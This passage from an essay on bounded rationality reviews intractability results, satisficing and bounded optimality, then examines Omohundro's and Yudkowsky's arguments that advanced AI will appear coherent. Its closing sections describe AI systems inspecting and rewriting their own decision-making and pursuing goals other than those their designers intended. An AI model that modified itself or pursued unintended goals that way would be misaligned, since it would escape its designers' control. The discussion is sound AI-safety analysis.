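This is right if the choices match on every possible menu. But economists observe only a limited number of choices, and choices that fit an intractable model may also fit a tractable one. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) accepts that a model of people playing games is unreasonable if it requires them to solve hard problems, but shows that their observed behavior quite often has another explanation that does not require this. In 2011, Federico Echenique and colleagues had proved a similar result for consumers'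 purchases. The hardness results therefore count against predicting optimal choices from every possible menu, but not against claiming only that past purchases fit some utility function.

Bossaerts and colleagues also argue that the as-if reading deprives the theory of its normative force. If beliefs are only a summary of choices, no outsider can call them misguided or propose a faster way to learn, and "one cannot 'help' the decision-maker". This goes too far, since seeing that his answers to Allais conflicted helped Savage. But the axioms do require only consistency. Someone looking for the best of 82 ways to fill a knapsack could try them at random, updating a consistent set of beliefs after each try, without violating any of Savage's axioms. After 200 tries he would still have about a 9% chance of having missed the best one, which he would have found within 82 tries by going down a list.

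### Five readings of "as if"

Chater and Oaksford's comparison with birds suggests that an agent can behave as if it had computed an intractable function without computing it. Van Rooij and colleagues consider five things this could mean.

Physical systems do not seem to escape this limit by settling into the best state without computing it. When pegs fixed between two glass plates are dipped in soapy water, a film forms that connects them. People have claimed that the film settles into the shortest network connecting the pegs, which is NP-hard to find. Scott Aaronson tried this in 2005. With four or five pegs the film often did form the shortest network, but with more it tended to get stuck in a network that was only better than its neighbors. Van Rooij and colleagues report that similar claims about folding proteins have also failed, and that neural networks and cellular automata are subject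 to the same limits as ordinary computers. P ≠ NP would not by itself rule out a fast quantum algorithm for NP-hard problems, but nobody has found one and few experts expect to.

The agent might instead compute the function unconsciously, by a process that looks nothing like multiplying utilities by probabilities. Some psychological models, for example, draw random samples where a statistician would calculate a probability. Their designers can often prove that the samples converge on the optimal answer given unlimited resources, but not that they get close within two seconds. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm of any kind can compute the function quickly in general. When one of these models is both quick and accurate in simulations, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the simulated inputs are easier than the general case.

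Chater and Oaksford also suggest that evolution or a long period of learning may have done the work in advance. If they mean that evolution settled which function the agent should compute, the agent still has to compute it for each new input. If they mean that evolution stored the answers, the agent can avoid the problem by looking them up, but the table quickly becomes enormous, as we saw with 30 options. People also understand sentences and sort objects that none of their ancestors encountered, so evolution can hardly have stored all the answers. Chater and Oaksford grant that flexible behavior may require some computation on the spot.

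Van Rooij and colleagues do not discuss the possibility that long preparation might produce a compact program specialized for inputs up to a certain size, roughly as happens when engineers train a neural network. P ≠ NP does not exclude this. But Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if NP-hard problems had compact programs for every input size, an infinite series of ever harder problem classes above NP would collapse to one of its lowest levels. Most complexity theorists do not believe that it collapses. So preparation probably can't make an intractable function tractable, though this conclusion needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

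### Rules of thumb

The two remaining readings allow the agent to make mistakes. On one, it uses a heuristic, a method that often, but not always, finds the best answer. Consider a shopper who tries to use up her budget by repeatedly buying the most expensive remaining good she can afford. With $9, she buys the $5 and $4 goods and spends it all. With $10, she buys the same two and has $1 left over, although the $5, $3 and $2 goods would have used up the budget.

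With a $10 budget, then, following this rule and maximizing the given utility function lead to different purchases, so she cannot be doing both. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that psychologists cannot describe a capacity with an intractable function and then explain it with a heuristic. A psychologist who accepts the heuristic has to replace the original function with the one the heuristic computes.

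*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) shows that the mistakes cannot be limited to a finite list of exceptions either. If a fast heuristic failed on only finitely many inputs, we could write those inputs down with their correct answers, check each new input against the list, and use the heuristic for everything else. This combined method would be fast and always correct, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

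A toolbox of heuristics would not solve the problem either. In the shopping case, we could run every heuristic and keep the most valuable bundle. If at least one found the best bundle each time, even if it was not always the same heuristic, we would again have a fast method that was always right.

### Coming close

On the last reading, the agent approximates the best choice, with a guaranteed limit on its error. Kwisthout and van Rooij point out in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* that "approximate" can mean at least three things. The answer may be almost as good as the best one, resemble it, or be very likely to be the best one, and it can meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

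Our shopper can easily get almost the maximum utility. Suppose there are 100 goods, each of which she could afford on its own, and the most valuable has a utility of 1,000,000. If we round every utility down to a multiple of 100, each good loses less than 100, so a bundle loses less than 10,000 in total. The best bundle is worth at least 1,000,000, since she could buy the most valuable good alone, so this loss is less than 1% of the maximum. A computer can solve the rounded problem by going through the goods one at a time and recording the cheapest way to reach each possible total utility, of which there are only about a million after rounding. The resulting bundle is worth at least 99% of the maximum, and finer rounding brings it as close as we like, in time that grows only polynomially.

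If P ≠ NP, though, no fast method can always find a bundle within two additions or removals of the best one. Suppose such a method existed. With 100 goods, there are only 5,050 ways to add or remove one or two of them, so we could quickly check the method's bundle and every variation on it. The best affordable one would be the best bundle overall, so we would have a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham prove the same result for a large class of NP-hard problems and for any fixed number of changes.

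A fast shopper can therefore guarantee herself 99% of the attainable utility on every menu, but she cannot guarantee that her basket will look much like the best one. This is awkward for Friedman's version of the as-if view. He wanted to predict what people buy, and a theory that is nearly right about the shopper's utility may still be wrong about what is in her basket.

Other problems are hard to approximate even in value. If P ≠ NP, no fast method can always find a group of mutual friends in a social network that is at least 1% as large as the largest such group. Bayesian inference in general is also hard to approximate, and Kwisthout and van Rooij report that this is true for most or all of the usual meanings of "approximate".

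Aiming for a choice that is good enough does not always help either. A shopper with $13 who will accept any bundle worth 13 still faces the subset-sum problem. But a perfect solution is sometimes easy to find. 3-SAT is NP-hard, but if each condition involves at most two variables, a fast algorithm finds values that satisfy every condition or shows that none exist. We have to examine each problem separately to find out what makes it hard.

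### People packing knapsacks

The shopping example is a special case of the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Bossaerts and colleagues give an example with ten items and a limit of 265. The obvious method, the greedy algorithm, packs the items with the most value per unit of weight first. In this example it packs five items worth 322 in total and leaves 42 units of weight unused, because the lightest remaining item weighs 43. The best set contains three items worth 375 in total.

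Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave eight knapsack problems to 20 volunteers. Each problem had 10 to 12 items, and a computer screen showed the running total of value and weight. The volunteers tried each problem twice, with four minutes per attempt, and earned up to $4 an attempt depending on the value of the items they packed.

Participants found the best knapsack in 37.4% of attempts, compared with about 10% expected from trying knapsacks at random. Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by counting how many items one has to choose correctly before the greedy algorithm will complete the best knapsack. In the example with ten items the count is three, so the greedy algorithm contributes nothing. About 77% of participants succeeded on problems where the count was zero, and about 7% on problems where it was four. An earlier study had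 found the same pattern in 124 people with the same problems. *Not so smart?*, a later experiment on the effects of "smart" drugs, found it too, with participants solving about half of the problems.

Many participants apparently did not know when they had succeeded. Of those who found the best knapsack on their first attempt at a problem, 31.2% failed to find it on the second.

These results are evidence that computational difficulty affects what people choose, not just how they think about it. But they don't show the effect of NP-hardness as such, because twelve items form only 4,096 sets, and a computer can check them all in a fraction of a second. The participants were limited by their memory, arithmetic and perhaps patience.

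The knapsacks they packed were also very good, averaging 97.4% of the maximum value, compared with 85.3% for a random full knapsack. They even came closer to the maximum value on the problems that fewer of them solved. Judged by their earnings, the participants look much like maximizers, but the maximizing model is wrong about which items they packed in more than 60% of attempts. Murawski and Bossaerts paid participants for the value they packed, not for finding the perfect solution, so earnings mattered more to them than the exact choice of items.

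### How often do hard cases come up?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. A fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs could be rare. Infinitely many numbers are squares, for example, but only 1,000 of the first million are.

Some complexity theorists think that in practice we already have much of what a proof of P = NP would give us. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, calls this situation "Optiland", in which AI and other advances bring most of the benefits while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Even a proof that P = NP might add little, because, as Basu and Sabin point out, it would not necessarily come with a method fast enough to use.

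Bossaerts and colleagues accept that people may never meet the worst cases. For several well-known problems, researchers have found that the hardest instances cluster in a narrow range. A knapsack, for example, is easy to pack if it has room for nearly everything or almost nothing. Bossaerts and colleagues say little is known about where everyday decisions fall, though many of the real-world instances that researchers have studied turned out to be hard. Their claim that Savage's theory is intractable in "many, if not most" decision situations seems to me to go well beyond this evidence.

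Liu concludes more carefully that any fast decision rule handles some source of signals badly. Someone who wants to mislead the agent might look for such a source. A shopper is unlikely to come across an intractable price list by chance, but a bet on the contents of an encrypted message is hard because encryption is designed to be difficult to break.

Liu also identifies a tractable case, in which the agent only has to do well on average, may fail with some small probability, and faces a moderate number of possible signals. The agent can then run the signal-generating program many times in each state of the world and use each signal's frequency as its probability. This gets within any chosen percentage of the best average utility in polynomial time. Whether Bayesian choice is intractable therefore depends largely on whether the agent must choose well after every signal or only on average.

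### Optimal in ordinary weather

Van Rooij and colleagues think psychologists should repair theories of optimal behavior rather than give up on them, and they explain the repair with the same bird. The bird may be unable to fly in a storm with extreme winds that change direction in complicated ways, but it flies well in ordinary weather. To explain this, we need to describe both the wing and the ordinary weather.

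An agent could similarly compute a restricted function that is defined only for normal inputs and agrees with the ideal function on all of them. In normal conditions, the agent would then behave exactly as if it computed the ideal function. Outside those conditions, its choices must differ from the ideal ones on infinitely many inputs, because otherwise the ideal function would be tractable.

Shopping is a good example, because the subset-sum problem is hard only when the numbers are long. For short numbers, a computer can go through the goods one at a time and record in a table the most utility that each possible amount of money can buy. A budget of $100 gives 10,000 amounts in cents, so with 40,000 goods the computer makes about 400 million entries, which takes a few seconds. A shopper with this program would choose the best bundle in any ordinary supermarket, assuming the utilities of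 different goods add up. If the prices and the budget had 30 digits each, no computer could hold the table.

Kwisthout and van Rooij describe a restriction of this kind for beliefs. The time needed to find the most probable explanation of some evidence in a Bayesian network depends mainly on the network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its connections are. For a network with 1,000 yes-or-no variables, the calculation takes roughly 2⁵ × 1,000 = 32,000 steps if the treewidth is 5, but about 10¹⁸ if it is 50. They suggest, on indirect evidence, that human beliefs may form networks of low treewidth, since learners who keep their networks simple are less likely to mistake noise for a pattern.

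Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham also set conditions for using this defense. A researcher must identify the features that make normal inputs easy, prove that the function is tractable for inputs with those features, and give evidence that the inputs people actually meet have them. Otherwise the researcher could count an input as normal whenever the agent got it right, which they compare to a shell game.

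With these conditions, the repair gives the as-if theory the kind of clause that Friedman's law of falling bodies needed for feathers. It can also make the theory more informative, because it predicts where optimal behavior will break down, though not what the agent will do then. Two shoppers may buy identical baskets in every supermarket in the country and still behave differently when the prices have 30 digits. One might buy the most expensive goods first, and the other might buy nothing. To predict what each would do, we would need to know how she makes her choices.

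## The view that procedures should be judged instead

Both views so far judge an agent by what it chooses. A third view is that when an agent has no way to find the best option, we should judge how it goes about choosing. For example, if two shoppers can't work out the best way to spend their budgets, one may still go about deciding more sensibly than the other.

Simon himself held this view and supported it with studies of expert chess players, who seldom consider as many as 100 lines of play before making a move, although there are far too many possible lines for any computer to search. They recognize familiar patterns of pieces, examine a few promising moves and stop when one seems good enough. In most positions nobody can prove which move is best, so it is more reasonable to criticize a player for not checking whether his queen was under attack than for missing the best move.

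### Stopping at a good enough option

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described a general rule for choosing among options. The decision-maker starts with an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option he should be able to find. He looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Simon called this satisficing. The aspiration level can rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

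We can compare satisficing with maximizing by considering the sale of a house, an example Simon used in 1956. Suppose one offer arrives each week, every amount between $300,000 and $400,000 is equally likely, and each week of waiting costs the seller $2,000. A seller who knows all this can calculate the best policy. If her best offer so far is r thousand dollars, waiting one more week raises it by an average of (400 − r)²/200 thousand dollars. This gain equals the $2,000 cost when r is 380, so she should accept the first offer of at least $380,000. On average she waits five weeks, sells for $390,000 and keeps $380,000 after paying for the wait.

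The best policy here is to satisfice with the right aspiration level. Simon knew of this equivalence, and George Stigler independently developed a theory of optimal search in 1961. But Simon did not think the equivalence justified maximization, because the seller would have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search when her situation was already too complicated for her. A satisficer can manage with a guess. If she guesses $360,000, she gets $375,000 on average, only $5,000 less than the best possible average. If she guesses $410,000, she never sells the house unless she lowers her aspiration level over time.

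Simon also counted a second method as satisficing: finding the exact optimum of a simplified problem. He and three colleagues used it for a factory that had to set its production levels without knowing its future sales. The general problem needed far too much computing. But if every cost is a quadratic function, a simple linear formula gives the best production level, and the factory has to forecast only its average sales. Simon and his colleagues expected the best decision in the model to be a good decision in the factory, though they did not believe that real costs were exactly quadratic.

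This leaves open how good a procedure has to be before we call it rational. For example, someone with very low aspirations can satisfice by taking the first option they find.

### The best program for a machine

Two computer scientists proposed a stricter standard in 1995. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, begin with a machine M, the programs it can run, and the environments E₁, E₂ and so on in which it may have to work, each with a probability. A utility function U assigns a number to everything that happens when the machine runs program l in a given environment. The value of the program is its expected utility:

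V(l) = p(E₁)U(l, E₁) + p(E₂)U(l, E₂) + …

An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

l* = argmax V(l), over all programs l that M can run.

"Argmax" means the program with the highest V. This is the expected-utility formula we began with, except that it ranks programs instead of options.

Russell and Subramanian contrast this with two older standards. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed, so it must calculate instantly. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

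One of Russell and Subramanian's examples is a machine that reads the zip codes on letters and drops each letter into a bin. Suppose a new letter arrives every six seconds, and a letter still unread when the next one arrives counts as a failure. The first three programs below have running times and success rates taken from one of their illustrations. The fourth is an exact program, added for comparison.

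| Program | Running time | Success rate if it finishes | Success rate with six seconds per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 seconds | 20% | 20% |
| B | 5 seconds | 50% | 50% |
| C | 7 seconds | 70% | 0% |
| D | 50 seconds | 100% | 0% |

Program D is calculatively rational but too slow to be useful. A perfectly rational sorter would put every letter in the right bin immediately, but no program on this machine can do that. If these four are the only programs available, B is bounded-optimal, although it gets half the letters wrong. On a machine ten times as fast, D would finish in five seconds and would be bounded-optimal instead.

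B also does best if the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. It then finishes in time for half the letters and reads half of those correctly, so its success rate is 25%, compared with 21% for C and 16% for A. The machine can also run several programs in turn and use the best answer it has when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks with different running times. With about six letters arriving per minute at irregular intervals, the best sequence of networks scored about 7% higher than the best single network on the same hardware.

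Some program always meets this standard, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. For example, a chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. Russell and Subramanian point out that at least one of these must have the best expected results in tournaments, though they do not identify it.

### What the utility function is for

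In this theory, the utility function belongs to whoever designs or evaluates the agent. Russell and Subramanian say that an agent may contain a representation of it but does not have to. The mail sorter's designer compares the value of a correctly sorted letter with the value of a missed one when choosing a program, and the sorter runs that program without making the comparison itself.

A program's value depends only on what the machine does and when. A lookup table that gave the same answers at the same times as program B would score the same. Bounded optimality is therefore closer to Simon's substantive rationality than it first appears, because only a procedure's results count and its steps don't also have to look reasonable. The difference is that we compare the agent's behavior with the best that any program could produce on the same machine, rather than with the best behavior imaginable.

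The claim that capable agents behave as if they maximized expected utility holds for a bounded-optimal agent in the sense that it behaves as if someone had picked its program by maximizing expected utility. Hardness results do not count against this. But the agent may not always choose the best option on the menu. The value of a program is an average, so the best program may do badly on rare or difficult menus in order to do well on common ones. Its choices may even be inconsistent, because a limited agent can sometimes gain by breaking the axioms, as a proof discussed later shows.

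### Explaining people's shortcuts

Psychologists have turned bounded optimality into a method for studying human thought. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, ask researchers to specify the problem a person faces, the mental operations available and the cost of each operation. The researcher then looks for the heuristic with the highest value of

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

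If people do not behave as this heuristic predicts, the researcher revises the assumptions about the problem or the mind and tries again. Unlike the rational analysis that Chater and Oaksford defend, this method includes mental limits in the problem from the start.

Lieder and Griffiths think that people already have good rules for most decisions from evolution, learning and childhood development, so they don't assume that people solve this optimization problem themselves. Some of these rules are very simple. For example, satisficing with an adjustable aspiration level is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information takes time, money or other resources.

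The method can make apparent mistakes look sensible. Simon's subjects predicted X 70% of the time, matching its frequency, and so got only 58% of the symbols right. They might have been recalling one earlier symbol at random and naming it. Recalling three symbols and naming the most common would raise their accuracy to 61% but take longer. If each recollection takes half a second and each response takes another second, recalling one symbol gives about 23 correct predictions a minute and recalling three gives about 15. Edward Vul and colleagues argued similarly in 2014 that people may do best in the long run by making many quick decisions from very few samples.

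But a subject who recalled nothing and always said X would make 42 correct predictions a minute. Whether the actual subjects were resource-rational depends on whether that policy was among the procedures available to them. A researcher who can decide this and adjust the costs after seeing the data can justify nearly any behavior, much as an economist can by picking the utility function afterwards.

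Independent evidence about people's speed and memory reduces this freedom, and the theory can then fail. For instance, people in experiments who judge which way a cloud of dots is moving gather more evidence before answering than would maximize their rewards. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. They offer their approach as a way of building models, not as a new standard for grading human judgment.

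### Deciding how to decide

Economists sometimes argue that nobody passes up an easy gain, just as nobody leaves a $20 bill on the sidewalk. In *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), Conlisk replied that the bill may be hidden in one of hundreds of cracks, and that a walker might have to reason through a complicated set of clues to find it, so it may be sensible to walk on. This suggests that we should subtract the effort of thinking from the gain and have the agent maximize the difference, but the agent would then have to think about how much to think.

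We can see the trouble by putting numbers on an example from Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). An agent can have either $100 or a prize that is worth $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent considers both answers equally likely, so each option has an expected value of $100. If it tested the number first, it would get $200 half the time and $100 the other half, or $150 on average, so the test is worth up to $50. But the agent may not know how long the test would take, or whether its calculator can handle 500 digits. It could investigate or buy a book of algorithms, but first it would have to decide whether that was worth it.

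Conlisk calls the original problem P and writes F(P) for the problem that includes the cost of solving P. Solving F(P) has a cost too, and including it gives F(F(P)), and so on without end. Each problem is often more complicated than the one before, so there is little reason to expect an agent that cannot solve P to solve F(P). Conlisk advises economists to stop at F(P) in practice, but he regards this as a compromise. He thinks something other than optimization, such as learning, has to end the regress.

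Lipman replies that the regress arises for the economist who builds the model, not for the agent. The economist lists the agent's options, its uncertainty about them, and the ways it could reduce that uncertainty. Those ways are further options, with uncertainty of their own, so the list grows. Lipman proves that it eventually stops growing if no single computation can reveal too much and the economist continues beyond the ordinary infinite sequence of levels. The finished list includes every way the agent could think further and all its uncertainty about doing so. No higher-level decision remains, so the economist can assume that the agent takes whichever option seems best to it.

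This shows that we can consistently model limited agents as optimizers, but not that they choose well, because the option that seems best to them may be terrible. In Lipman's model, an agent can wrongly feel certain that the number is prime and take the $100 without testing it.

Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) shows that, under very weak conditions, agents who do not know all the logical consequences of what they know can still be represented as maximizing expected utility. Because such weak conditions rule out few patterns of choice, the result supports the claim that an agent's choices fit some utility function much more than the claim that they are optimal for a given one.

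Bounded optimality avoids the regress more simply. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximize expected utility after allowing for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian object that finding the best deliberation for a single decision is often harder than the decision itself. They compare whole programs instead, so a program does not have to work out whether it is the best one. The mail sorter runs program B on every letter without comparing it with the alternatives. Reasoning about how to deliberate may still improve decisions enough to justify the time it takes, as when a chess program decides how far ahead to search, and the best program will then do some of it.

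Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, discusses the regress together with the puzzle that it sometimes seems rational for limited agents to deliberate rationally and then act irrationally. Thorstad reviews two responses to both problems. One weakens the norms of rational action. The other makes the rationality of an act depend on the rationality of the deliberation behind it. Someone who accepts the second response could say that program B's mistakes are not irrational, since they come from the best procedure the machine can run.

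### Who finds the program?

If the agent does not choose its own program, a designer, evolution or learning has to find one. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves the difficulty to the search for a program.

They define an adaptation problem. Given a set of situations, the possible actions, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible minds, the task is to find a mind in that class whose average score reaches a threshold while the resources it uses to run stay below a limit. They prove that this is NP-hard for three kinds of mind that psychologists have proposed partly because they make decisions quickly: resource-rational minds, minds with a toolbox of simple heuristics like those Gigerenzer studies, and minds made up entirely of specialized modules. The problem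 remains intractable even when the required score is well below the maximum.

The proof works like the earlier argument about the shopper. Suppose we have nine people and a list of trios who are willing to work together, and we want to know whether we can divide them into trios from the list. The general puzzle, with any number of people, is NP-hard. Rich and colleagues show how to translate any such puzzle into an adaptation problem, so a process that could quickly find good minds for every environment could also quickly solve every puzzle of this kind.

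A program that maximizes expected utility by brute force can be short, and the same program works in any environment. It tries every action in every situation the agent might be in and keeps the action with the highest expected utility. Evolution could find such a program easily, but it would run so slowly that an animal using it would starve before finishing its first decision. The hard work of identifying good actions has to be done either before the agent acts or while it is acting.

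Rich and colleagues anticipate the objection that evolution is a random process with no goal. They answer that random search is subject to the same limits, so it cannot reliably solve intractable problems either.

Evolution could still have produced good minds despite their result, which concerns processes that succeed in every possible environment. Evolution on Earth had to work only on Earth. It also did not have to succeed every time, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly" to both thinking and evolution, in that it tends to present solvable problems, but they admit that this is not yet an explanation. To explain it, a researcher would have to identify the features of our world that make good minds easy to find, just as van Rooij and colleagues require researchers to identify the features of inputs that make a choice easy.

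Moving work from individual decisions to an earlier search for a program can also reduce the total computing time. If a search takes a million seconds and finds a program that saves one second on each of a billion decisions, it saves a thousand times as much time as it takes. This does not help when the search would take longer than the age of the universe, but many useful searches are much shorter.

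For machines like the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give fast algorithms that find the best sequence of programs under several common patterns of deadlines. They also prove that small errors in learning have a limited effect. If each learned program is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and the estimates of the programs' quality are also accurate to within 0.01, the resulting sequence is very likely to be within 0.03 of the best.

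For richer classes of programs, they expect strict bounded optimality will be hard to achieve, so they propose a looser standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine. They show how to build a single program that meets this standard whatever the deadlines turn out to be. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and so on. A machine four times as fast is enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

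Engineers who train neural networks face a version of the adaptation problem. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a network of only three units can fit a given set of examples. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable weights. They use far more units than the smallest network that would fit the data, and they accept good weights that need not be the best.

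Training can therefore produce a very capable program that is not the best one for its machine. We usually cannot tell how far short it falls, because we would have to know the best program ourselves. Simon made the same point about firms. We also learn little from a high average score about how the program behaves in unusual situations. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a situation that comes up once in a million decisions can change the average by at most one millionth, so training does very little to correct the program's behavior there.

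## The view that capable AI will look coherent to us

Defenders of a fourth view of the "as if" claim accept that no agent can be perfectly consistent. They argue that a highly capable AI may keep some inconsistencies after training, but no serious ones that people could predict, so as far as we can tell it will behave like an expected-utility maximizer.

### Omohundro's argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro was one of the first to apply the coherence argument to AI. In a talk published alongside his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he admitted that the economists' theory of rational agents fits people rather badly, but he expected it to describe advanced AI extremely well.

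1. An agent that does not behave as if it maximized expected utility, for some utility function and some probabilities, can lose resources without gaining anything it values.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will find and remove such weaknesses in itself, because lost resources make it harder to achieve its goals, whatever they are.

If both premises are true, a sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility.

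The usual illustration of the first premise is a circular trip. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, adapted Omohundro's version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (2015). An agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. Once in San Francisco, it would rather be in San Jose and pays another $50. In San Jose, it would rather be in Berkeley and pays $50 to go back, so it has spent $150 to end up where it started. If the agent consistently prefers more money to less, staying in Berkeley would have been better by its own standards.

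To support the second premise, Omohundro (2009) compares AI with evolution and markets in *AGI-08 Talk*. Evolution and markets tend to remove irrational behavior, but only where a competitor is already exploiting it. This would explain why people behave sensibly in situations common in their evolutionary past and make systematic mistakes in new ones. An AI that can inspect and rewrite its own program could also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

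Omohundro said that an AI would want to eliminate its irrationalities if that was "not too expensive in terms of resources", and he called rational behavior with limited computing "the central practical question". He thought AI would be trivial with unlimited computing. To recognize what is in a photograph, for example, a machine could feed every possible scene into a graphics program until one produced the same picture. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that the utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer, and points out that Omohundro expected real agents to be only approximately rational.

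Omohundro also predicted that an advanced AI would store its preferences as an explicit utility function, since this takes few resources and makes circular preferences impossible. If San Francisco has a higher utility than Berkeley, and San Jose a higher utility than San Francisco, then Berkeley cannot have a higher utility than San Jose. But storing a utility function is much easier than maximizing it. The shopper with six goods and a shopper with 40,000 could both write down the utility of each good, but the second might still be unable to find her best bundle.

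### Getting rid of cheap mistakes

Yudkowsky's essay gives a second example of a dominated strategy, based on Allais's gambles. Two ten-sided dice will produce a number from 00 to 99. With a switch at A, the agent wins $1 million if the number is 90 or higher. With the switch at B, the agent wins $5 million if the number is 91 or higher. The switch starts at A. Like many people, the agent prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B.

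Then the first die comes up 9. Setting A would now give the agent $1 million for certain, while B carries a 10% risk of getting nothing. The agent prefers certainty here, as many people do, and pays another cent to move the switch back. It would have been two cents richer if it had never touched the switch. If the first die had shown any other digit, the agent would have won nothing with either setting and wasted one cent.

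Many processes could end such behavior. The agent or its programmers may notice that it is wasting money on taxis. A training process that rewards results will favor a version of the agent that keeps the $150. Nobody has to recognize the behavior as irrational, as long as it causes a loss and a better alternative is easy to find. Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, adds competition, since consistent agents may have an advantage over inconsistent ones. She concludes only that advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility. On her account, coherence can make some behavior less likely without ruling any out.

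Yudkowsky then grants, as a complexity theorist would point out, that perfect coherence is "too computationally expensive for bounded agents to achieve". His example uses the rule that two statements can never be more probable together than either is alone. An agent may break this rule if we ask it how likely a certain theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that the theorem and a certain lemma are both true. The agent may see from the lemma how to prove the theorem, and so give a higher probability the second time.

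For instance, an agent that has checked only that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide 8,051 might reasonably give a probability of about 50% to the statement that 8,051 is not prime. Suppose we then ask for the probability that 8,051 is not prime and also equals 90² − 7². The agent checks that 8,100 − 49 is 8,051, factors the difference of two squares as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97, and answers that both statements are certainly true.

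At any given moment, this agent thinks the pair no more probable than the single statement, because finding the factors also makes it certain that 8,051 is not prime. Only someone who compares its answers over time would see the inconsistency. To avoid it altogether, the agent would have to think of every useful lemma before answering any question.

Yudkowsky suggests two weaker claims that could survive this objection. The first is that some standard of rationality exists for limited agents, including rules for being uncertain about mathematics, and that advanced agents will appear to people to follow it strictly. He finds this plausible but admits that the standard's content is still largely unknown. The second is that people will not be able to predict any specific, large violation of coherence. He thinks practical conclusions should rest on this second claim.

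He argues that if a person can work out that the agent is about to make a certain mistake, the agent, which has more computing power, can work it out too. A mistake large enough for people to care about also does enough damage for the agent to bother avoiding it. Similarly, a club player watching a strong chess program can't name a bad move that it is going to make, because the program would also have rated that move as bad. But the program may still make moves that a perfect player would avoid.

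### Where the argument might fail

Yudkowsky himself lists several exceptions. The most important for trained systems is probably that a process might make an agent very capable without removing an inconsistency. As we saw, training for a high average score hardly corrects behavior in situations that come up once in a million decisions. Yudkowsky adds that the agent must also tolerate the inconsistency, because otherwise the agent will remove it. His argument therefore depends, like Omohundro's, on whether AI systems will examine and repair their own decision-making.

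Another exception is an inconsistency that never harms the agent. The agent has no reason to use even a little computing power to remove it, so people might be able to predict it.

Engineers might also get a powerful agent by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such an agent would be capable without having gone through much optimization. Yudkowsky also allows that some unusual designs may escape the argument, and that there may be an undiscovered theory of rational choice that is better than expected utility. He therefore advises developers not to let an AI system's safety depend on its coherence.

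His step from "we cannot predict any specific violation" to "we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent" deserves more suspicion than he gives it. He says he knows of no relevant case where this would fail. But a car insurer cannot predict which customers will crash this year, and it would soon go bankrupt if it assumed none would. Similarly, we can have good reason to expect an agent to make mistakes without being able to predict any specific one.

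### What kind of maximizer?

Yudkowsky's argument supports a weakened version of the claim that an advanced AI's choices will fit some utility function. The AI may violate the axioms, but not in any large way that people can foresee. The argument does not support the claim that the AI will compute the maximum. He thinks exact probability theory and decision theory are out of reach even for an advanced agent, which could at most follow an approximation that takes less computation.

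It does not show that the agent's choices will be optimal for a utility function given in advance. The shopper who keeps buying the most expensive good she can still afford spends her $10 on the $5 and $4 goods, although the $5, $3 and $2 goods would be a better bundle if we value goods at their prices. But if we instead assign the six goods utilities of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, from the cheapest to the most expensive, each good is worth more than all the cheaper ones put together, so her rule picks the best bundle at every budget. With $10, the bundle she buys is worth 8 + 4 = 12, and the alternative is worth 8 + 2 + 1 = 11.

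Her choices from these goods are therefore coherent, and nobody could lead her through a series of choices back to where she started, but she isn't maximizing the function we gave her. An AI could look coherent in the same way and still do badly at the task its designers intended.

### Are there coherence theorems?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, attacked Omohundro's first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He noted that people in AI safety often cite theorems as having established the premise, and argued that none of those theorems does.

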